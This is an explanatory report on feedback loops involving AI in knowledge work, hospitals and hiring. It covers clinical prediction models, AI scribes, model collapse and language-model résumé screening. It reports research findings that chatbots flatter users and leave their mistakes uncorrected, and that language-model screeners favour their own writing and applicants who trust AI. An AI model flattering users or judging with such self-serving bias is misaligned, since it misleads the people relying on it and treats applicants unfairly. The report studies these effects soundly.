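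The same kind of loop can also improve knowledge. *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) links human ability, data quality and model ability in a set of equations. In these equations, all three can grow together when people rely on AI lightly, but heavy reliance leads to decline. The researchers chose the equations to illustrate these possibilities and did not fit them to data, so the equations don't show which path people are on now.

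### The effort of asking for something different

People may also accept a model's default answer because changing it takes too much work. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, treat this as a trade-off. A journalist with slightly unusual political views can ask a chatbot for a draft. She can then spend time explaining what she wants, accept a draft that doesn't quite match her views, or write the article herself. In the model, a user of the AI tries to minimise

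expected mismatch² + λ × information shared,

where λ is the cost of communicating with it. The AI knows how preferences vary across the population. If it learns nothing about a user, it produces the average, and the more she tells it, the closer it gets to what she wants.

If preferences follow a standard bell curve and λ is 1, everyone within about 0.87 standard deviations of the average, or 61% of people, accepts the default. When λ is 0.1, about 34% do. The people who give up most are those at the edge of this group, whose preferences are just close enough to the average that explaining them isn't worth the effort.

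Castro and colleagues then simulated what happens when each new AI learns from the previous round's output. When everybody had to use the AI, variety recovered slightly after the first round because people explained themselves more. But the AI then became so narrow that more of them gave up explaining, and variety eventually collapsed. When people could do the task themselves with moderate effort, those with the most unusual preferences stopped using the AI. Their work restored variety to the training data, which made the AI useful to them again, and the cycle started over.

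Variety falls here even if the first AI knows everyone's preferences perfectly, so the cause differs from the sampling errors in the model-collapse experiments. Making communication easier slows the decline and, in a simplified version of the model, can prevent a complete collapse. It also weakens the effect of a biased AI, though people's output still shifts somewhat toward the bias. The model assumes every output is equally good, so it fits matters of taste and opinion better than questions with a right answer. Job applications and student essays, which later sections cover, involve both.

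Easier personalisation could create a different problem if the AI mainly learns to agree with each user. Qiu and colleagues argue that this would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones, a concern that also applies to social media feeds. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which found that flattering answers were common across leading chatbots. These answers made people less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, yet people preferred the flattering answers and trusted them more. Training on users' ratings could therefore reward answers that leave people's mistakes uncorrected.

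## Healthcare: treatment decisions and medical records

Hospitals use predictive models to help decide who gets treatment and language models to document care. Both can affect the patient records that developers use to train later systems. In 2024, 71% of nonfederal acute care hospitals in the US used predictive AI, up from 66% in 2023, according to ASTP (2025), the government's health-technology office. Most of them used it to forecast patients' risks, such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* reports that generative AI has since become the more common of the two.

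### Patients excluded by a forecast

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical decision loop involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The treatment is expensive and can cause serious complications, so the hospital in the example offers it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival.

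1. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 gives a 9% chance of survival to a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant.
2. From 2020 to 2025, doctors follow the model and do not offer ECMO to such patients, who die.
3. The hospital retrains the model on these deaths, and the forecast falls to 0%.

The first forecast reflects how patients did when some of them could still get ECMO, while the second reflects only how they do without it. If ECMO improves, the model can't learn this, because nobody in the group receives it. A bank has the same problem with rejected applicants, but it at least knows that their repayment records are missing, whereas the hospital has a complete record of deaths that seem to confirm the model's forecast. The drop to 0% assumes that no patient survives without ECMO.

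The hospital's rule also treats a low chance of survival as a sign that treatment won't help. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that ECMO may be futile for someone with end-stage heart failure who can't have a heart transplant, but may still help a stem-cell patient who is also likely to die.

Doctors faced a similar problem before they had machine-learning models. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses patients in a coma after a cardiac arrest. After the first 24 hours, the main cause of death among these patients is withdrawal of life support. Once it is withdrawn, nobody can tell whether the test that predicted a poor outcome was right.

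These hidden mistakes can spread to new tests. Mertens and colleagues cite an estimate that one established test wrongly predicts a poor outcome for 7.7% of patients who could have had a good one. Among 1,000 such patients, that would be 77 people. If doctors withdrew treatment from all 77, their records would show poor outcomes. A new machine-learning test that correctly predicted their recovery would appear to have made 77 errors, while one that copied the old test's mistakes would appear to have made none. Researchers can't easily fix this by continuing treatment, because some patients may survive in a condition they would have wanted to avoid.

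### When accuracy rises and patients do worse

A useful model can also look inaccurate, like the readmission forecast in the first section. In Balcarcel and colleagues' second example, a model predicts that a patient with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Staff give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays normal. The model appears less accurate when treatment prevents what it predicted, so the hospital might stop using it.

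van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when accuracy is misleading in this way. They consider a model that divides patients into two groups and a hospital that treats only the group whose predicted probability is above a threshold. Before it had the model, the hospital treated either everyone or no one. The paper gives two definitions:

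- A model is **harmful** to a group if the group's outcomes are worse than before the hospital used the model.
- A model is **self-fulfilling** if its AUC stays the same or rises once the hospital uses it. As in the lending simulation, AUC measures how well the model ranks people, and here ties count as half.

The second definition is about the model's accuracy across all patients, so it is more technical than the everyday idea of a prophecy that comes true.

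The main example is radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital decides to give it only to patients likely to live at least six months. Its model predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows, and patients with slow-growing tumours tend to live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds the treatment from the patients it would help most.

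The next table shows how this could work with invented survival rates, if half the patients have each kind of tumour.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Six-month survival, slow-growing | Six-month survival, fast-growing | Survival overall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70% | 50% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 70% | 30% | 50% | 0.70 |

Ten more patients in every hundred die within six months, but the model's AUC rises because the gap between the two groups has doubled. A hospital that monitored only AUC would think the model was working well.

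Since the model changes treatment for only one group, a change in AUC, taken together with the hospital's earlier treatment policy, can show whether that group is better or worse off.

| Who gets treatment now | Who got it before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good forecast | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good forecast | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
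| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

These results assume that the mix of patients stays the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that AUC can't fall if a hospital treats the patients who are forecast to do well and the treatment helps everyone at least a little. This holds however accurate the model was at the start. In their simulations, AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1 while patients did worse, even with treatments of ordinary strength.

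Hospitals can also check a model's calibration: of the patients given a 30% chance of an outcome, 30% should have it. This check would reveal a problem in the radiotherapy example, where the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours but only 30% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old records and still calibrated in use has not improved any group's outcomes, because for each group either the treatment did not change or the change made no difference.

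A loss of calibration shows that something has changed, but not whether patients benefited. A successful sepsis warning would lose calibration too. Retraining can then hide the change. A retrained radiotherapy model would correctly predict 30% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so the hospital would keep withholding treatment from them. This model is stable in the sense used in performative prediction, but it harms patients.

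The theory leaves out much of what happens in hospitals, where models use many features and doctors rarely treated all patients or none before a model was introduced. It shows that harm can occur even when a model is accurate, but not how often this happens.

### Retraining after a successful warning

Suppose patients with certain symptoms have a 40% risk of sepsis. A hospital gives early treatment to anyone whose predicted risk is above 30%, which halves their risk. The hospital then sees sepsis in only 20% of these patients, so its retrained model predicts 20% and stops warning about them. Without early treatment, their risk returns to 40%, and the next retrained model warns about them again. If the cycle continues, these patients do not get early treatment under every second version of the model.

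In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated such loops with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions at hospitals in New York and Boston. They used real admissions but simulated how staff responded to the models' warnings and how well the resulting treatment worked. They set the models to catch 90% of the patients who would have the predicted outcome. They then measured specificity, the share of patients without that outcome whom a model did not flag.

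After one retraining, a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, depending on how well treatment worked and how often staff followed the model. This was probably because treatment had saved some patients with clear warning signs. The retrained model linked those signs less strongly to death, so it had to flag many more people to catch 90% of deaths.

One model can also spoil the data for another. When the simulated hospital first used a model that warned of kidney injury and later built one to predict death, the second model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When the hospital used both at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains that preventing one complication also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed from it. The developer of a new model might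 not know that an older one has already changed the records.

Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every setting. They recommend that hospitals record which patients a prediction affected, so that developers can account for its effects. Their figures depend on assumptions about staff and treatments that a hospital could rarely check in advance. The lower specificity also measures a loss of accuracy, not the number of patients injured, and the original warnings may have saved lives.

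### Notes that a language model drafts

An ambient scribe records a doctor's conversation with a patient and uses a language model to draft a note, which the doctor can edit before it enters the patient's record. These tools have spread quickly. *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care* reports that their use in one health network rose from 2.7% to about 31% of outpatient consultations in the 16 months to December 2025. In a 2026 survey of US health systems, 68% used AI for note-taking, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*. Use was lower among British general practitioners in August 2025, when 14% of the 1,003 who answered a survey for *Ambient AI in primary care* had a scribe.

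These figures count consultations or users, so they don't measure how much of the text in medical records was written by models. Researchers know more about model-written text in medical journals. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) estimates that 89% of papers in a large public archive showed such signs by the end of 2025.

AI-drafted clinical notes contain errors that could mislead doctors and later models. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) examined a two-month trial at the University of California, Davis. Doctors checked 356 drafts and found that 18% left out something they would have included and 11.5% contained invented information. Some drafts had both problems. About 5% had an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it, such as wrongly stating that a patient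 had diabetes.

Across 960 model-written notes with editing data, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. An unedited note might be accurate, so these figures don't measure how many errors reached the record. The doctors had also volunteered for the trial and rated notes from their own appointments.

Human review can remove many mistakes from medical notes. *For the record*, a review article, cites a study of notes made with speech recognition in which review cut the share with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But the article warns that omissions are hard to catch, because the doctor has to remember something that isn't on the page. If a symptom is left out of a note, a model later trained on that note can't learn about it.

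Doctors may also correct how certain a draft sounds. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared 62,811 sections of AI drafts with the final notes. In the passages they rewrote, doctors added hedging words such as "possibly" to 4,803 sections that had none and removed all such words from 3,135. The most common swap was from "likely" to "possibly".

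This looks like a useful correction for the text loop, but the effect is small. The rewritten passages contained 49% more hedging words than the originals but were also about 43% longer, so hedging was hardly more frequent per word. The researchers' word list also had far more terms for uncertainty than for certainty.

Scribes may also affect the data that predictive models use. The analytics firm Trilliant Health found that billing shifted towards codes for more complex visits after hospitals adopted them. The shift was 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients, according to the health-industry outlet HLTH (2026). The firm thinks more complete notes are a likelier explanation than fraud. Even so, better note-taking could cause a model trained on billing codes to overestimate how sick patients are.

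### Training medical models on their own reports

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, tested what would happen if machine-written records completely replaced human ones. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an old language model with 124 million parameters, on 216,307 real chest X-ray reports, and had it write the same number of new reports. They trained a fresh copy of GPT-2 on those reports alone, used it to write the next set, and repeated the process until they had trained four generations on synthetic text.

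The reports' vocabulary fell from 12,078 words to about 200, and 95% of the last generation's reports followed a narrow template. In the sample the researchers analysed, those reports never mentioned a mass, a nodule or a fracture. The general theory of model collapse predicts this loss of rare cases.

The researchers repeated the test with Qwen3-8B, a newer model about 65 times larger, and 1,000 notes on glaucoma patients. This time the vocabulary more than tripled, but many of the new words were unrelated to medicine, and terms for the different types of glaucoma became 78.5% less common. A hospital that tracked only vocabulary size would have missed this decline.

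The decline also occurred when a larger version of GPT-2 wrote discharge instructions based on patients' actual diagnoses and medications. Useful advice, such as when to take a drug or return to hospital, fell from 7.89 to 1.18 instances per 1,000 words.

#### False reassurance from X-rays

The paper also reports results for R2GenGPT, which combines an image model with a language model to write reports on X-rays. Every generation was trained on the same 9,781 real images, but with reports written by the previous generation. The rate of false reassurance, meaning reports of "no acute findings" despite serious disease, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%.

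The exact numbers are uncertain. By one measure in the paper, detection of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, fell from 82% to 30%. By another, the last generation reported the condition in 95% of images, although it also classified 95% of images as normal. The loss of variety is clearer, since the share of unique reports fell from 96.2% to 0.9%. R2GenGPT used beam search, and sampling might have slowed the decline, as it did in Taori and Hashimoto's experiments.

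In a separate experiment with a model that generates X-ray images, the share of images classified as male rose from 53% to 70% after four generations, and the estimated ages clustered around 60. The model was not a language model, and the poor quality of the later images could have affected the estimates of sex and age.

#### How much the doctors rewrote

Two physicians edited 100 discharge summaries written by successive generations of a language model until the summaries were fit for use, without knowing which generation had written each one. They rewrote 56.8% of the text from the first generation, which was trained on real summaries, 65.4% from the second, and an average of 87.6% from the third and fourth.

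The first model was therefore much weaker than the commercial scribe at Davis, where doctors changed a median of 9% of words. The tasks and measures differ, but the gap suggests that the experiment is weak evidence of how quickly a modern system would decline.

He and colleagues conclude that informal human review won't be enough to stop bad text from entering records. Their evidence is limited, because the two physicians rewrote most of the worst summaries. The experiment did not test whether busy doctors would let errors through. The researchers also did not train the next model on the corrected summaries, which is how editing could interrupt the loop.

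All of these experiments are worst cases, since every generation after the first was trained only on synthetic text. Real hospitals still have their old records, and many doctors write their own notes or edit the drafts. He and colleagues acknowledge that contamination may happen more gradually in practice.

### Which remedies worked

He and colleagues tested three remedies with GPT-2 and X-ray reports: mixing real reports into each round of training, producing more synthetic reports, and filtering the data. The filter kept the synthetic reports that most resembled real ones and favoured unusual real reports, to protect rare cases.

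The table shows how well the final models predicted real reports, measured by perplexity (lower is better). The model trained on real reports scored about 5.4.

| Training data in each round | Perplexity after four synthetic generations |
|---|---|
| 5,000 synthetic reports | 211.5 |
| Synthetic reports only, rising to 25,000 | 346.6 |
| 25% real | 8.2 |
| 25% real, filtered | 8.1 |
| 50% real | 6.8 |
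| 75% real | 6.2 |

Adding synthetic reports worsened the model's perplexity on real reports, but replacing a quarter of the synthetic reports with real ones prevented most of the damage. Perplexity doesn't measure whether the model still writes varied reports, however. With 25% real data and no filter, its reports used only 43 different words, compared with 62 when it had no real data. Filtering raised this to 93, which is still a tiny vocabulary for radiology.

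The results for X-ray images were also mixed. With 25% real data, filtering improved image quality by 40%, to nearly the level reached with 50% real data and no filtering. Using 50% real data brought the share of male images back to about 53%, but reduced the error in the age distribution only from 10.3 to 8.6 years. With 75% real data, the error was still 7.6 years.

He and colleagues say that training data may need to be at least 50% to 75% real, though they acknowledge that the best share will vary. They call for permanent labels on AI-generated text in medical records, a minimum share of human-written data in training, and a clinician's approval of any AI-written document for patients. A yes-or-no label would not distinguish an unedited AI draft from one a doctor had largely rewritten, so a developer would also need to know what the doctor changed.

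### When a model reads AI-written notes

An AI-written note can mislead another model even before that model is retrained. A hospital might use one model to summarise a patient's stay and another to read that summary when the patient leaves. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested this in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, using real records of 300 hospital admissions that predate AI scribes.

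In the first experiment, the researchers added AI-written summaries to the records and asked other models to describe each patient's time in hospital. They compared the results with those from records padded with the same amount of copied human text. When AI summaries made up half of the record, another model rated the descriptions 0.47 points less accurate on a five-point scale. The researchers call the effect modest, but by one measure the descriptions became less similar to the doctor's own for all seven models tested. Rewording human notes with AI had no clear effect, so the likely cause was what the summaries contained or left out, not their style.

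In the second experiment, a model added an unsupported diagnosis to an existing note as an open possibility. The main model under test repeated the diagnosis in 24.6% of cases where it often occurs alongside the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% of cases where it rarely does. It almost always described the diagnosis as possible, not confirmed. Standard quality measures did not detect the problem.

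The original note stays in the record, so each new summary is another chance to repeat the mistake. If each of four summaries had an independent 24.6% chance of repeating it, the chance that at least one would is 68%. But Liu and colleagues tested only one round, and summaries by the same model might not be independent. A clinician judged that only 14 of 24 inserted diagnoses were unsupported. The model repeated seven of those 14, and the clinician thought five could lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

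In real hospitals, AI scribes have made some notes shorter and others longer. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found that notes were about 690 characters shorter with a scribe, while a review, *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening*, cites increases of up to 542 characters elsewhere. Neither paper tested how such notes affect medical models later trained on them. A hospital could test this by training two models on notes from the same months, one with AI-drafted notes and one without, and comparing the models on cases that doctors had checked independently.

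## Employment: screening and job applications

Hiring is especially prone to decision loops because employers rarely find out how rejected applicants would have done the job. Language models complicate this further, because applicants now use them to write applications and employers use them to read those applications. Most of the evidence covers single links in these loops, and researchers have had to simulate what happens over several rounds of hiring.

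### Where rejected applicants leave the data

Employers mostly use automated screening at the start of hiring, when recruiters cut a large pile of applications to a short list. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) cites a 2021 survey in which 94% of employers in the US, UK and Germany used some automated tool to filter or rank applicants. The more advanced tools are predictive models that learn from an employer's past applicants.

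Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs at a firm. The loop starts when the tool scores them and recruiters interview 50 of those near the top. The firm hires 5, and managers later record how well they perform. The firm or its software vendor can then retrain the tool on these records. What the next version can learn depends on which outcome it predicts.

| What the tool predicts | Applicants with a known outcome | Main weakness |
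|---|---|---|
| Whether a recruiter would interview them | 1,000 | Copies the recruiters' preferences |
| Whether the firm would hire them after an interview | 50 | Learns nothing new about the other 950 |
| Whether they would do the job well | 5 | Learns nothing new about the other 995 |

Employers have the least data on the outcome that matters most to them, a problem known as selective labels. As the loan officers' example showed, the choice of outcome can also determine whether a model copies past prejudice or reverses it.

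Amazon drew wide criticism for a résumé-screening algorithm that marked down applications containing the word "women", as in "captain of a women's crew team". A decision loop can preserve such a bias. If a tool gives low scores to graduates of unfamiliar colleges, recruiters stop interviewing them, and the next version of the tool has no new results to correct the mistake.

### Interviewing people the model is unsure about

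An employer could break this loop by interviewing some applicants partly to learn about them. Li and colleagues tested this idea on applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a Fortune 500 company. They compared the company's recruiters with two algorithms. The standard algorithm picked the applicants with the highest estimated chance of being hired if interviewed. The exploring algorithm also gave credit for uncertainty:

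score = estimated chance of hire + c × uncertainty of the estimate,

where c controls how much the algorithm explores. Suppose the firm has interviewed 400 people from well-known colleges and hired 30% of them, but has interviewed only 10 from a small college and hired two. A standard algorithm prefers the well-known colleges, at 30% against 20%. If we measure uncertainty by the standard error and set c to 2, the scores become about 35% and 45%, so the exploring algorithm tries more graduates of the small college. If the firm has interviewed 100 of them and still hires only 20%, their score falls to 28% and the algorithm turns back to the others. Exploration therefore fades as evidence accumulates.

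The researchers replayed the company's past applications and let each algorithm choose whom to interview. They then retrained each algorithm on the results of its choices, but only for applicants the company had interviewed.

| Who chose the interviewees | Share who were Black or Hispanic | Share who would be hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

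Both algorithms found far more people the company would hire than its recruiters did, and both selected more women. Compared with the recruiters, the standard algorithm halved the share of interviews that went to Black and Hispanic applicants, while the exploring algorithm more than doubled it. The exploring algorithm's rate of hires per interview was five percentage points lower than the standard one's. It still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did when the researchers hid race, ethnicity and gender from it.

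The hiring rates are partly estimates, because many of the applicants the algorithms chose were never interviewed. Li and colleagues inferred how they would have done from the results of similar applicants who were interviewed. This method works only if recruiters weren't choosing people for promising qualities missing from the data. They could check this because the company assigned applicants to résumé screeners at random. Applicants who got past strict screeners did no better than those who got past lenient ones, so the screeners don't seem to have been selecting for such qualities.

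A larger weakness is that "hired" reflects the company's own judgment, which may be biased. Performance ratings and promotions were available for only a small group of employees, though in that group they matched the algorithms' scores more closely than they matched a model of the recruiters' choices. The shares in the table also cover the whole period, so they don't show whether the standard algorithm's gap grew with each retraining.

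Exploration should be most useful when the applicants change. In an extension, Li and colleagues simulated changes in how likely different applicants were to be hired, and exploring algorithms learned about these changes more effectively. But they found no firm that reported using this kind of algorithm. Whoever pays for the extra interviews also bears the cost immediately, while later applicants and recruiters get much of the benefit.

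### What audits of working systems show

A rejected applicant can apply elsewhere, and another employer may collect the evidence that the first one missed. This is less likely if both employers use the same vendor. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) studied models from pymetrics, which built screening tools for many employers. It found adverse impact, meaning lower selection rates for some groups, and systemic rejection, in which a person is rejected from every position they apply for.

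Because the pymetrics models always give the same result for the same data, the researchers could calculate how 939 applicants would have fared with 495 of them. No applicant failed with every model, but applicants had to try about 25 positions before the share rejected from all of them fell below 0.1%. People who send only a few applications to employers that share a vendor could therefore still leave no record of success with any of them.

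*Applied and Filtered* (2026) audited five years of decisions from a public employment agency's partly automated hiring system. The system's measured fairness changed over time, and differences between sectors, salary levels and combinations of groups did not show in the overall figures. A one-off audit could have missed both the change and these differences. But the change alone is not enough to identify a feedback loop, since the applicants, vacancies and recruiters may also have changed.

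Evidence of demographic bias in language models is limited because it usually comes from a single round of screening. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared callback rates for men and women across 13 models. The largest gap was 5.8 percentage points, for Claude 3 Haiku, released in 2024. The four models released in 2026 all had gaps below 0.7 points.

A gap like this doesn't grow by itself, because a general-purpose language model that screens résumés learns nothing from the employer's hires unless someone retrains it on them. But if a firm trains a separate predictive tool on the people its language model let through, that tool inherits any gap in the selection. Developers could also widen the gap by training on model-written text, as the experiment with synthetic biographies suggested for gender and occupation.

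### When the same model writes and reads a résumé

Employers have a newer worry, which is bias based on the software an applicant uses. Self-preference is a language model's tendency to rate its own text above equivalent text by people or other models. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025, since revised) tested for it using 2,245 résumés that people wrote before language models became common.

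The researchers removed the opening summary from each résumé and had a language model write a new one from the remaining sections. They then gave the model both summaries in random order, without the rest of the résumé or a job description, and had it choose the stronger one. They tested three OpenAI models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini) and four openly available ones: DeepSeek-V3, Qwen 2.5-72B, Llama 3.3-70B and Mistral-7B. They added two very small Llama models for comparison.

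The larger models had self-preference scores of 67% to 82% after adjustment for length, tone, vocabulary and similar features. The score is how often a model chose its own summary minus how often it chose the human one. GPT-4o's score of 82% means that it would choose its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9% of the time. Mistral-7B scored 28%, and the smallest Llama model showed no self-preference.

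A model could also prefer its own summaries because they are better. To check this, 18 people judged 30 pairs each. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3-70B consistently chose their own summaries even when the human judges had preferred the human-written original. The preference was weaker but still present when the models only polished the human summaries.

Results were less consistent when both summaries came from language models. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12% and over Llama's by 15.5%, while GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's to its own. None of these preferences was statistically significant when the researchers used human judgments as the standard of quality, although the sample was small. People who had used no model faced a larger disadvantage.

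Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Each simulation entered five candidates twice, once with the human summary and once with a summary by the language model doing the shortlisting. The model picked four of the ten résumés, so an impartial one would pick two of each kind on average. Résumés with the model's own summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than those with the human summary, depending on the occupation. At 60%, they would fill about 2.5 of the four places on average. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and smallest in fields such as agriculture.

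#### Two ways to reduce it

The researchers tried telling the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written a résumé. They also tried a majority vote among the main model and the two smallest Llama models, which had little or no self-preference.

| Self-preference | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3-70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 82% | 79% | 72% |
| Instruction to ignore the source | 61% | 30% | 60% |
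| Majority vote | 30% | 23% | 29% |

The vote worked better, but much of the improvement could have come from added noise. If the two small models had chosen at random, they would have outvoted the large model a quarter of the time, whichever résumé it chose, and so halved its self-preference. The actual reductions were 60% to 71%. An employer would also need to know whether the panel still picked the better résumé.

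### What causes self-preference

Researchers disagree about why models favour their own text and how often they really do. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) summarises the main explanations. A model may recognise its own writing, or it may favour text it finds predictable, which its own text usually is. Stronger models may also prefer their own answers because those answers are better.

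*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) finds that tests can overstate how much models prefer their own answers. When a model has to choose between its own wrong answer to a hard question and a correct one, it may not be able to tell which is right. If it guesses, it will pick its own answer half the time, and a researcher may count this as self-preference. The paper repeated the tests from four influential studies and compared each model's verdicts on its own answers with its verdicts on similar answers from other sources. On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference those tests had measured.

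This objection is weaker for the résumé experiment. A model that guessed between two summaries shown in random order would pick each one half the time and score zero, so guessing can't explain a score of 82%. Differences in quality between the summaries are a better alternative explanation, because the adjustment relied on measurable features of the text and the human judges saw only a small part of the sample.

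Familiarity alone doesn't explain why models favour their own text. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared texts that were about equally predictable to the judging model. It measured self-preference as a ratio, where 1 means none. Among the most predictable texts, the ratio was 1.48 on a programming test but only 1.03 on a medical test. On the programming test, it was 1.88 when the model recognised the text as its own.

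### Newer models and complete applications

*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with more recent models. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates in each of ten jobs. Nine of these models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, then scored the applications from 1 to 10 using the letter alone, the CV alone and both together, in 414,000 evaluations overall.

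When the models saw only the letter, the average score varied by up to about half a point in either direction depending on the writer. Adding the CV reduced the largest advantage from 0.45 to 0.12 points. Self-preference in this more realistic setting ranged from almost nothing for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.22 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The résumé experiment, which showed only short summaries and forced a choice between them, therefore probably overstates how much self-preference would affect a complete application.

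Small differences still matter near a cut-off. The researchers ranked 50 candidates by CV and gave the top 25 letters written by Llama-3.1-8B, a small free model that scored badly. The bottom 25 got letters from DeepSeek V3.2. When everyone used the same model, about two of the 25 stronger candidates lost their places because adding a letter changed the scores. With this pairing, 1.8 more lost their places, the worst result of all the pairings.

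Applicants who rely on small models that run on their own computers are most at risk, because every evaluator marked down letters written by these models. Applicants who write without AI might do worse still, but the experiment included no human-written letters. The candidates also had not applied for these jobs, so their letters may have been less convincing than genuine ones.

Bias also depended on the screening model and on whether it was given the CV. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most biased evaluator when given only letters and the most neutral when also given the CV, while DeepSeek V3.2 became more biased with the CV.

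Measurable features of the text explained nearly all the differences between writers. For example, evaluators strongly favoured letters that closely matched the job description. Knowing which model wrote a letter explained almost nothing more after accounting for these features. This suggests that self-preference in hiring is mostly a shared preference for certain writing, and that telling a model to ignore who wrote a letter will leave much of it in place.

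### Whether the advantage would compound

Xu and colleagues suggest that self-preference could cause "lock-in" over repeated rounds of hiring. More applicants would adopt the favoured model, its style would dominate applications, and its advantage would grow. This is a conjecture, because they did not simulate a second round of hiring or retrain any model.

Lock-in becomes a feedback loop in the sense used here only if the favoured style also reaches a training set. An employer might train a new screening tool on its recent hires, many of whom had used the same chatbot, and the tool could learn that the chatbot's style predicts success. Developers might also collect published résumés and cover letters as examples of good writing.

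The newer experiment gives mixed evidence on whether this will happen. Evaluators from different companies tended to agree on which letters were best, so applicants would face similar pressure wherever they applied. But the evaluators agreed much less when the CV was available. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues also expect the ranking of models to shift as companies update them, which would make it harder for one style to keep its advantage.

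A hiring tool could also entrench its own use by selecting people who trust AI. Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, rewrote the introductions of 566 résumés to express different attitudes to AI while keeping the qualifications the same. All seven language models favored applicants who trusted AI over those who stressed checking its work. The résumés expressing trust won 42 to 81 percentage points more of the comparisons than they lost.

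The researchers then used GPT-4o to simulate company boards whose members all had the same attitude to AI. Boards that trusted AI approved 86.5% of proposals with a serious flaw, while sceptical boards approved 14.9%. Both approved 97.5% of the sound proposals. Trusting boards were also keener to hand decisions to AI. A firm that screened with such a model might therefore end up with managers who rely on it more.

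The board simulation is the weakest part of the study because the researchers instructed GPT-4o to act as someone who trusts or doubts AI, and real managers are less uniform. When the candidates differed, attitudes to AI had only a limited effect compared with real differences in qualifications. The researchers simulated the hiring and the boards separately and did not let the boards choose the next screening tool.

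### What happens to the cover letter

If a chatbot can tailor a cover letter in seconds, employers who read applications themselves learn less about the applicant from it. A carefully tailored letter used to be what economists call a signal that an applicant was able and interested, because writing one took effort. Future records of which letters led to good hires would also become less useful.

Galdin and Silbert's *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) studied programming jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short proposal and a price. Before language models became common, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, a substantial advantage when most prices ranged from $30 to $250. Workers who sent more tailored proposals were also more likely to complete the job. After language models spread,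 employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted whether a worker would complete the job.

To estimate who would gain and lose, Galdin and Silbert built a mathematical model of the earlier market and removed the information in the proposals. In this simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to need higher pay, so they were hired less often when employers had little to compare except price. Average wages fell by 5%, while employers as a group hardly gained or lost. The simulation assumes that proposals carry no information at all, and the researchers did not observe these changes in actual hiring.

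Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform after it launched a cover-letter writing tool in April 2023. They analysed more than 5 million letters sent over eight months. Only workers with certain memberships could use the tool, and employers couldn't see who had used it. Workers who had previously written generic letters improved the most. Most users barely edited the result, and over 75% of the letters written with the tool were sent within a minute.

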